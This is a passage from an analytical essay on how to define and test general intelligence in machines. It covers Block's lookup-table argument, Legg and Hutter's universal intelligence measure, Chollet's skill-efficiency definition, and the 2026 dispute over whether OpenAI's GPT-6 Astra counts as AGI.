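The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ particles. Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores one reply to each remark and arranges the remarks and replies as a tree. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so nobody could build that machine either.

A critic can therefore say that the machine is physically impossible and so irrelevant to real machines. Block replies that a definition must fit possible cases as well as actual ones. If someone defines a square as a shape with four equal sides, a rhombus without right angles refutes the definition even if nobody has drawn one. The critic could instead offer the repaired definition as a law of human psychology. But physics rules out the machine by limiting how much information fits into a given space, so Block thinks the machine could exist in a world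 with different physics and the same human psychology.

Another way to exclude Block's table is to add a condition against exponential growth. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. But this condition concerns how a system produces its replies, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism.

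The lookup-table argument works against any human-comparison definition based on a closed list of text-based tasks with time limits. A large enough table would match the human standard on all of them and so qualify as intelligent under the definition. The argument is much weaker against using the same tasks as a test. Since nobody can build such a table, a machine that talks sensibly for an hour must be producing its answers some other way.

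A machine that doesn't rely on a giant lookup table could still be less intelligent than it seems. Block suggests that a small table combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people in a conversation test. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a similar possibility, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A language model may never have seen a test question but still work out the answer from similar ones in its training data. Unlike Block's giant table, this is possible in practice, so evaluators have to rule it out.

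### Ryle on acting intelligently

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligence lies in how a person acts, not in a hidden act of thinking that comes first. Thinking can itself be done well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an intelligent thought before it, that thought would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. When a mountaineer crosses icy rocks in the dark, for example, her intelligence consists in testing her footholds, saving her strength and staying ready for a slip as she walks.

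A single step doesn't show whether a climber is walking intelligently, just as one bullseye doesn't show whether someone can shoot. We need to know what the climber would do if the wind rose or a rock came loose. Ryle called such traits dispositions. Brittleness is a simple disposition because a brittle glass does little besides break easily, but intelligence shows itself in indefinitely many ways, many of which nobody could list beforehand. A closed list of tasks therefore can't define intelligence, though it can provide evidence of it, as a driving test provides evidence that someone can drive.

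Ryle's view is a form of the behaviourism that Block attacks, and a follower of Ryle could answer that the machine's ability isn't open-ended, because its replies run out after an hour. Block responds that ours run out too, since no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. The follower might say that we could go on if we didn't die or run out of memory, whereas the machine's table of replies would still end. Block grants this, but observes that it separates our language abilities from the limits of our memory, which requires talking about what goes on inside us.

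Block's reply is convincing against a strict behaviourist. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine is intelligent can accept both arguments, because they lead to similar practical advice. Ryle's argument is a reason to test the machine in situations its makers did not foresee, and Block's is a reason to find out where its answers come from.

### The claim that AI has already reached human level

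In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous reports that they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can reason from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

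Chen and his colleagues reject requirements that individual people fail to meet. Nobody is free of error or good at everything, so they don't require a machine to be either. They also don't require it to work like a brain or surpass us. Johnson explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

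This is a strong argument against holding machines to a higher standard than people. But the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, compares the problem to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been trying hard to make convincing fakes. When a person answers a question, we already know that she has a human brain, and usually that she isn't reading the answer off a phone. With a language model, we know that its developers trained it to produce text like ours.

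Chen and his colleagues could reply that weaker evidence may still be enough if there is plenty of it. Maudlin also claims more than his comparison supports when he cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. The two sides disagree about whether those models are unintelligent. His comparison is more useful for deciding which evidence to collect. Problems unlike anything in the training data matter most, because a mere imitator should do worse on them.

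In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the definition itself is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are presumably those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to separate intelligence from a good imitation. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is yellow too. Feser holds that success at mathematics and science results from intelligence, which consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

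The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer. Chen and his colleagues name mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and they could extend that list without using the word "cognitive". They could also point out that people recognised gold from samples long before anyone knew about atoms. But pyrite fooled some of those people, who needed further tests, such as weighing the metal, to distinguish it from gold. Chen and his colleagues likewise need further tests to distinguish intelligence from performance that only resembles it.

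Feser believes that no test is necessary. We know the stage magicians Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however well they perform, because sleight of hand can only imitate it. In the same way, he argues, a computer can only simulate intelligence, because it responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. But this assumes that no amount of such processing could add up to understanding, which defenders of machine intelligence deny. They can reply that nerve cells also respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings. Feser holds that the human intellect isn't physical, which answers this reply but makes his argument depend on that view.

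Other objections depend on which human abilities the definition covers. Some critics object that language models have no bodies. Chen and his colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent, and that requiring a body is anthropocentric. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds this reply puzzling because their own definition refers to what humans can do. They could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task. Will Conner thinks general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. Chen and his colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say would be intelligent if it answered correctly whenever anyone asked. Conner says this claim needs far more argument.

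Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The experimenters found this real difference without looking inside the models, by recording confidence and reasons as well as verdicts. It therefore supports Ryle's demand for varied tests at least as much as Block's interest in mechanisms. Their further complaint that models struggle with long tasks quickly became outdated, at least for software.

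*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, rejects Chen and his colleagues' question. Magnus argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The difficulties with weights and categories support him. Still, Chen and his colleagues have made it hard to deny that language models do many of the things for which we call people intelligent.

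### When failure does not show a missing ability

Critics of AI often make the opposite mistake and conclude that a machine lacks an ability because it failed a task. Linguists and psychologists guard against this by distinguishing performance from competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, and panic can make a competent student perform badly.

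Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines that make errors no person would make. Such an error may come from a deep difference in ability or from a superficial obstacle. A strange mistake is therefore a reason to investigate further, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to make such mistakes. False-belief tests, for example, ask what a character will think when she doesn't know that something has changed. A system might pass without the competence being tested because it has seen many such stories, or fail despite having it because of something else in the question.

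Psychologists who study animals faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the 1980s the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human vertebrate species. If a goldfish learns a task more slowly than a rat, it may be less hungry, or worse at seeing the signal or working the equipment. Researchers would have to rule out such explanations before attributing the difference to intelligence.

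A defender of Macphail's argument could explain away any failure, by a goldfish or a machine, because there is always another condition to try. To avoid this, anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should name the obstacle in advance, remove it and see whether the failure disappears.

People get such allowances more readily than machines do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this could happen in grammar tests if researchers expected near-perfect scores from models but dismissed people's slips as performance errors.

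Millière and Rathkopf identify two further habits of this kind. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can cause such failures:

- The test may demand a second, irrelevant skill.
- The model may have too little computation to reach the answer. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars and getting larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few rounds of internal processing it preferred "jars", but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks", the right answer.
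- Another process may interfere. Small networks can learn a general method for a type of addition and still make mistakes, because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

The other habit, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a model's success because the model doesn't work as people do. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method. They say a lookup table of sums lacks this competence because it can't handle sums it doesn't contain. This test reasonably separates tables from methods, but it wouldn't rule out Block's machine during its hour-long test, when no conversation is new to it. To judge that machine, we would need to know how it works.

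Millière and Rathkopf say that human abilities are still a sensible place to start looking, provided that evaluators don't treat them as requirements. Evaluators also shouldn't define an ability in biological terms, because then no computer could have it by definition, and testing computers for it would be pointless.

### Changing the conditions

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical. The models tended to answer yes, and the researchers concluded that the models could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. If half the sentences on such a test are ungrammatical, a model that always answers yes scores 50%, the same as the average score from random guessing.

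Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the models on the same material using a different method. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can compare its probabilities for two sentences that differ only in their grammar, without asking it anything. Suppose a model gives "The keys are here" a probability of six in a million and "The keys is here" one in a million. It passes because the grammatical sentence has the higher probability, even if the model would have answered yes when asked whether each sentence was grammatical. Hu and her colleagues concluded that models match human judgments on key constructions in English grammar. Millière and Rathkopf report that in a similar study by Hu and Michael Frank, comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking the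 models which sentence was better.

These results suggest that the models were sensitive to grammar all along, and that the original question also required them to report on it. But reporting is also an ability, and a machine that corrects essays needs it to point out which sentences are wrong, so the first test was better for that purpose.

Unequal test conditions can also make comparisons between people and models misleading. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had faced.

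A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 could match or beat the average person at several kinds of analogy, including puzzles made of letters. *Response* (2023) used made-up alphabets to test whether GPT-3 was only repeating its training data. One begins x y l k w b f z t n. In a typical puzzle, x l w f becomes x l w t, and the question is what y k b z becomes. The last letter moves two places along in this alphabet, so the answer is y k b n. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps. Critics took this as evidence that the models could not really reason by analogy.

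Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed GPT-4's failures to trouble with counting instead. GPT-4 was bad at finding a letter's position in a list, which a person can do by running a finger along the alphabet. When they let it write and run short programs, which it could use to count, it performed at roughly human level, significantly better than it did without them. Macphail's critics could accept this kind of check, because the researchers removed one obstacle and the failure largely went away.

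GPT-4 with a programming tool is a different system from GPT-4 alone. If the tool only counted, the model still had to work out the analogy, but a judgment about the two together doesn't automatically apply to the model by itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) raises a problem for the idea that GPT models fail these puzzles because they have trouble counting. It found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place. Trouble with counting therefore explains failures well when a puzzle requires a jump of two places, but less well when the model only has to find the next letter.

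## Definitions without a human standard

Defining intelligence without mentioning people might avoid these problems. Such a definition requires no sample of adults and no choice between the median person and the expert. Someone still has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each one gets, so the problems of partition and weighting may remain.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

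The best-known definition of this kind comes from two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After comparing many psychologists' definitions, they took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π).

Here π is an agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so it halves with every extra bit. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

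There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the correct number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter cite the fact that IQ tests reward a preference for simple explanations as part of their evidence that the preference is intelligent, but people wrote those tests for people.

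To see how the formula works, imagine that there are only two environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. In the second, it can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for nothing and earn a larger one on the way down. Both games are Legg and Hutter's, but the numbers here are invented. If the shortest program for the button game is 3 bits long and the one for the slide is 5, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects rewards of 0.8 on the buttons and 0.2 on the slide, and agent B expects 0.3 and 0.9. Their scores are

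A: 0.8/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.106
B: 0.3/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.066.

The formula handles the splitting problem rather well. If an evaluator divides a game into 1,024 variants, the program for each variant usually needs about ten more bits to specify which one it is. Each variant then gets roughly 1/1,024 of the game's weight, so together they count for about as much as the game did. Under equal weights, splitting a task increases its total weight, which is why splitting arithmetic in two could put the machine ahead.

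### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a reference machine, a universal computer that the evaluator chooses in advance. On a machine with a built-in command for slides, the slide game might take 3 bits and the button game 5. A would then score 0.050 and B 0.122, so B would count as more intelligent. In this example, a one-bit change can reverse the ranking, because A leads if the button program is at least one bit shorter than the slide program, and B leads otherwise.

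A partial answer to this problem is that any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. Ten extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long text, but they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

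Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the choice of reference machine is unrestricted, changing the machine can change an agent's score by almost the full range of the scale. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could fully run and that gets the highest possible score on whichever reference machine it uses. Suppose that AIXI, using one machine, starts by pressing the left button. In one possible environment, pressing left first brings no reward ever, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. A second reference machine can give this environment 99% of the total weight. On the second machine, the same agent scores at most 0.01, and an agent that presses right first scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective", and they also proved that for any computable agent, even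 one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the top as we like.

A defender can object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" has the same structure, because a language with a short word for "grue" makes strange predictions look simple. The proofs therefore show only that the mathematics doesn't rule out unnatural machines, not that scores would vary wildly between sensible ones.

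Under a definition based on human comparison, one agent can dominate another, and then the weights don't affect which ranks first. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice forever and punishes the other's. GPT-5 can dominate GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains only because those domains leave out environments that reward GPT-4's mistakes.

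We also don't live in an average of all computable environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car.

### People against a simple program

Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the definition is therefore not straightforward.

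In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave people a simplified version of such a test. In each of seven games, the player moved among three to nine connected cells. Two objects called Good and Evil also moved among the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. Players could do well by working out the pattern and going where Good was about to be. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would earn about 0 on average.

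Twenty doctoral students, researchers and professors each played all seven games, a total of 350 moves. Q-learning did the same. It is a simple program that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Insa Cabrera deliberately gave players few clues about the games. The symbols were neutral, with no skull for Evil, for example, and most players said they didn't understand how the games worked until about halfway through. Q-learning had an advantage because Insa Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of settings on similar games and kept the best. The test was also only loosely related to Legg and Hutter's formula, since it varied the number of cells instead of sampling environments according to their complexity. The result is therefore weak evidence against the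 formula, and with only twenty people it can't show that people and Q-learning were equally good.

The result looks wrong because we expect people to be more intelligent than the program, and Insa Cabrera wanted to find out whether the test would reflect that difference. We expect it because professors can do many things that Q-learning can't, so we are already using people as a standard for judging the test. Someone who refuses to use people in this way has to take seriously the possibility that the twenty academics are no more intelligent than the program.

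Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to keep checking definitions of intelligence against people. It adopts four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The new concept can differ from the old one in some cases. Zoologists, for instance, stopped counting whales as fish but still counted cod and herring. A concept of intelligence that rated professors and Q-learning as equally intelligent would fail the similarity requirement, as would a concept of fish that left out cod.

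Chen's own definition combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition doesn't use humans as the standard, but someone still has to decide which predictions matter, because a weather model and someone who knows the village gossip can each predict things the other can't.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a game by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice, he asks how much skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. For a single task, a simplified version of his measure is

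efficiency = difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience),

where the difficulty depends on how far the task differs from what the system has already met.

Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard, and the difficulty is 1,000 for both. The first starts with 900 units of relevant knowledge and needs 100 units of experience, while the second starts with 100 units of knowledge and needs 400 of experience. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of knowledge and experience gives an efficiency of 1 for the first program and 2 for the second, even though the first needs less practice. This measure improves on counting successes because a program gets less credit for a skill that its makers built in.

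Chollet's measure needs a unit for knowledge and experience. He bases this unit on program length, as Legg and Hutter do, so his measure also depends on the choice of a reference machine. The overall score is an average over a chosen scope of tasks, and the evaluator may value some tasks more than others. Chollet acknowledges that the score depends on these choices.

Chollet reintroduces the comparison with humans when he applies his definition. Comparing a machine fairly with a person requires them to start with similar knowledge, so his ARC puzzles, which include ARC-AGI-2, assume only what psychologists think people have from birth or early childhood, such as the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals, along with simple counting and geometry. A creature that evolved without solid objects would do badly on these puzzles even if it learned very efficiently in its own world.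 This is a limitation of the puzzles rather than the definition, since an evaluator could choose different priors and a different scope for that creature.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Chollet that learning is important but deny that people are general at all. They argue that evolution made us good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and recognising objects, and that we call ourselves general because we can't see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but good chess programs easily beat him, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards and that people are bad at it. Bats and other animals also do things that we can't, such as echolocation.

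Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already argued publicly that people aren't general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. They consider the brain general, meaning that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people never have enough of these and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

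Neither side's sense of "general" is much use for comparing people with machines. Every finite system can represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, so by that standard neither a person nor Deep Blue is general, and the word doesn't distinguish them. Hassabis's sense is too broad, because a program that tries every possible solution could learn a great deal with unlimited time, and Legg and Hutter observe that this might not require much intelligence. The useful question is which of two systems can learn more kinds of task with the same resources, and the answer depends on how we count kinds of task.

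Carlsen's defeats also show less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. They reflect how well he plays chess, whereas generality is about how many different things he can do. Most people can do many different things, even though they are mediocre at them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Learning speed is easier to test than mastery of every task at once, but the definition keeps a human standard because the system must exceed people. Elsewhere, they define the system as one that must exceed people only at anything "important" that we can do.

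The words "important" and "utility" determine how much each task counts, as weights do in other definitions. Suppose one system takes an hour to learn to diagnose engine faults and ten hours to learn to write contracts, while another takes ten hours to learn the first and one hour to learn the second. A mechanic and a lawyer would disagree about which adapts faster. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined utility precisely, and that the choice of definition is largely separate from their argument. Nobody can calculate an overall learning speed without that definition, though their case for specialisation may not depend on it.

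### What the no free lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

A lamp has been on for two evenings, and you have to predict the next two. There are four possibilities: it is on both evenings, only the first, only the second, or neither. Predicting "on" twice gets 2, 1, 1 or 0 evenings right, an average of 1 across the four possibilities, and every other prediction has the same average. If the lamp instead has a one in two chance of staying on both evenings, and the other possibilities have a one in six chance each, predicting "on" twice gets 4/3 right on average and predicting "off" twice gets only 2/3.

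The no free lunch theorem shows that no method of learning works without assumptions about which problems are likely. It does not show that general intelligence is impossible in a world with regularities. The theorem weights all problems equally, which is another use of the principle of indifference and describes a world in which past observations don't help predict the future. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight. This answers the theorem, but it makes the score depend on their weights.

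Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a specialist that uses the same energy on a few tasks should do better at them. This assumes that effort on one task does little for the others, but learning to read helps with law, medicine and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but say it can hurt when the tasks compete. How much a general system loses to specialists therefore has to be found by experiment, not from the theorem.

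### Scales for what a task demands

Evaluators can also describe tasks by what they demand of whoever attempts them. An early example is the C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built from letter sequences. As Legg and Hutter describe it, each question has a complexity calculated from the length and running time of the program that generates the pattern. The ranking of questions therefore doesn't depend on how many people get each one right. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12.

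Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have since extended the idea to language models, with separate scales for demands such as reasoning and knowledge. A question might need a lot of reasoning and little knowledge, or the reverse. They rate many questions on every scale and measure how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and its levels on all the scales make up its ability profile. The researchers report that these ratings help predict which questions a model will get right, including questions from tasks that are new to it.

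This method avoids the problem in the earlier multiplication example, where the mix of questions decided whether the system or the person came first. If we use the number of digits as a demand scale and fit a curve like METR's to each set of results, the system's success rate falls to 50% at about six digits and the person's at about ten. Adding a thousand more three-digit problems would make these estimates more precise but would not systematically move them. The two estimates don't show that the system is still better at short problems, but the full curves do.

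People still have to choose the scales and describe their levels, and they can easily misjudge what is demanding for a machine, because recognising a face feels easy to us and multiplying large numbers feels hard. Test results can reveal such mistakes. If a scale rates one group of questions as more demanding than another and models succeed equally often at both, the scale isn't measuring something that limits those models. In Insa Cabrera's experiment, scores fell as the estimated complexity of the games rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people. Complexity therefore made the games harder for both, although it explained only a small part of the differences in scores.

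A profile from demand scales describes a system but does not define intelligence. To say that one system is more intelligent overall than another, we have to either add up each system's scores across the scales or show that it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar gives a formal reason to expect that even definitions without a human standard will depend on choices about what to measure and how. He argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and limits on resources such as time and memory. A system can be general relative to one distribution and not another.

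He poses a dilemma for anyone who wants an absolute notion of generality. If the family of tasks includes everything, it includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the family leaves those out, the meaning of "general" depends mostly on the choice of what to leave out.

Legg and Hutter avoid the first half of the dilemma, because an agent can have a high average score without succeeding at every task. But their measure is still relative to a distribution over tasks, which is given by the weights in their formula.

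Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the distribution can take away a system's AGI status. Suppose the threshold is success on 95% of tasks and a system succeeds on 95.5%. If an evaluator moves one percentage point of weight from tasks the system can do to tasks it can't, its success rate falls to 94.5% and it no longer qualifies. But the success rate can never change by more than the weight that moves. The argument therefore gives good reason to distrust a sharp line between AGI and everything else, but much less reason to distrust a measure of breadth.

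His other main result is that no computable procedure could correctly classify every system as AGI or not. Evaluation can still be useful, just as programmers learn a lot from testing even though no procedure can find every bug in every program.

### Choices that evidence can correct

If every definition of general intelligence requires a choice of tasks, a more useful question is whether evidence could reveal a bad choice. By this measure, demand scales reduce arbitrariness the most. They make the result depend less on the mix of questions, and a badly designed scale will fail to predict success on new questions. Chollet's definition also reduces arbitrariness, because experiments can show how much practice a system needed, although the scope of tasks and the unit for prior knowledge must still be chosen.

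Legg and Hutter's definition needs no list of tasks and largely solves the splitting problem, but the choice of reference machine now determines the weights. No experiment could show that one reference machine was right and another wrong. In Goldfeder and colleagues' definition, the same choice depends on the word "important", which is easier for readers to understand but also to overlook. Majumdar removes none of these choices, but on his account an evaluator who hasn't stated them hasn't yet made a claim.

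## Judging a claim that a machine has reached human level

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". We can judge either statement by going through the choices behind a human-comparison definition in order and seeing how the speaker made each one.

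### Which definition they meant

The AGI Society examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports, however, that Brockman used OpenAI's own definition, "systems generally smarter than humans". It attributes this phrase to OpenAI's charter, but the charter instead defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. "Generally smarter" also doesn't specify which tasks count or which people the machine has to beat, so nobody could check Brockman's claim even if The Next Web is right.

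In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that one model or another, perhaps Astra or the one before or after it, would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about how people use the term, so a survey could test it without anyone testing Astra.

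Huang gave no definition. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company. That is a reason not to treat Huang's confidence as evidence, though, as The Next Web says, it doesn't make him wrong.

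### Which tasks, and how much they count

Since neither man named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed. They include Turing's imitation game and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They also include ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet at the end of 2024. Success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. In comments on Astra's launch, reposted as *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

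ARC-AGI-3, another test on the Society's list, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave Astra two very different scores.

Other researchers apply different standards. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google still thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because mastering language opens up an unlimited range of other tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading.

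The table puts these standards beside two from earlier definitions.

| Standard | What the system must do | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | Probably yes, on evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Agüera y Arcas | Use language for an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, like the models of 2023 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, which ARC Prize does not treat as proof of AGI |
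| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | The launch scores don't settle it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% in ten domains | None without a score for Astra |
| Marcus and Brundage | Succeed at eight of ten hard tasks | Not on the evidence at launch |
| Bach | Learn from little data with little computing power | No |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | None, since Astra alone has no body |

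A supporter and a critic can therefore accept the same results and still reach opposite verdicts. Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI is here but "barely competent", accuses Marcus of taking advantage of this. It points out that he helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with the ten tasks, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint about difficulty is reasonable, but Marcus and Brundage published their list almost two years before Astra came out, so Marcus did not make it harder in response to Astra's success.

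The choice of tasks also affects how large an advance Astra seems. Under the same conditions on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks and worse, by a similar margin, on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version the next day.

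### Which people

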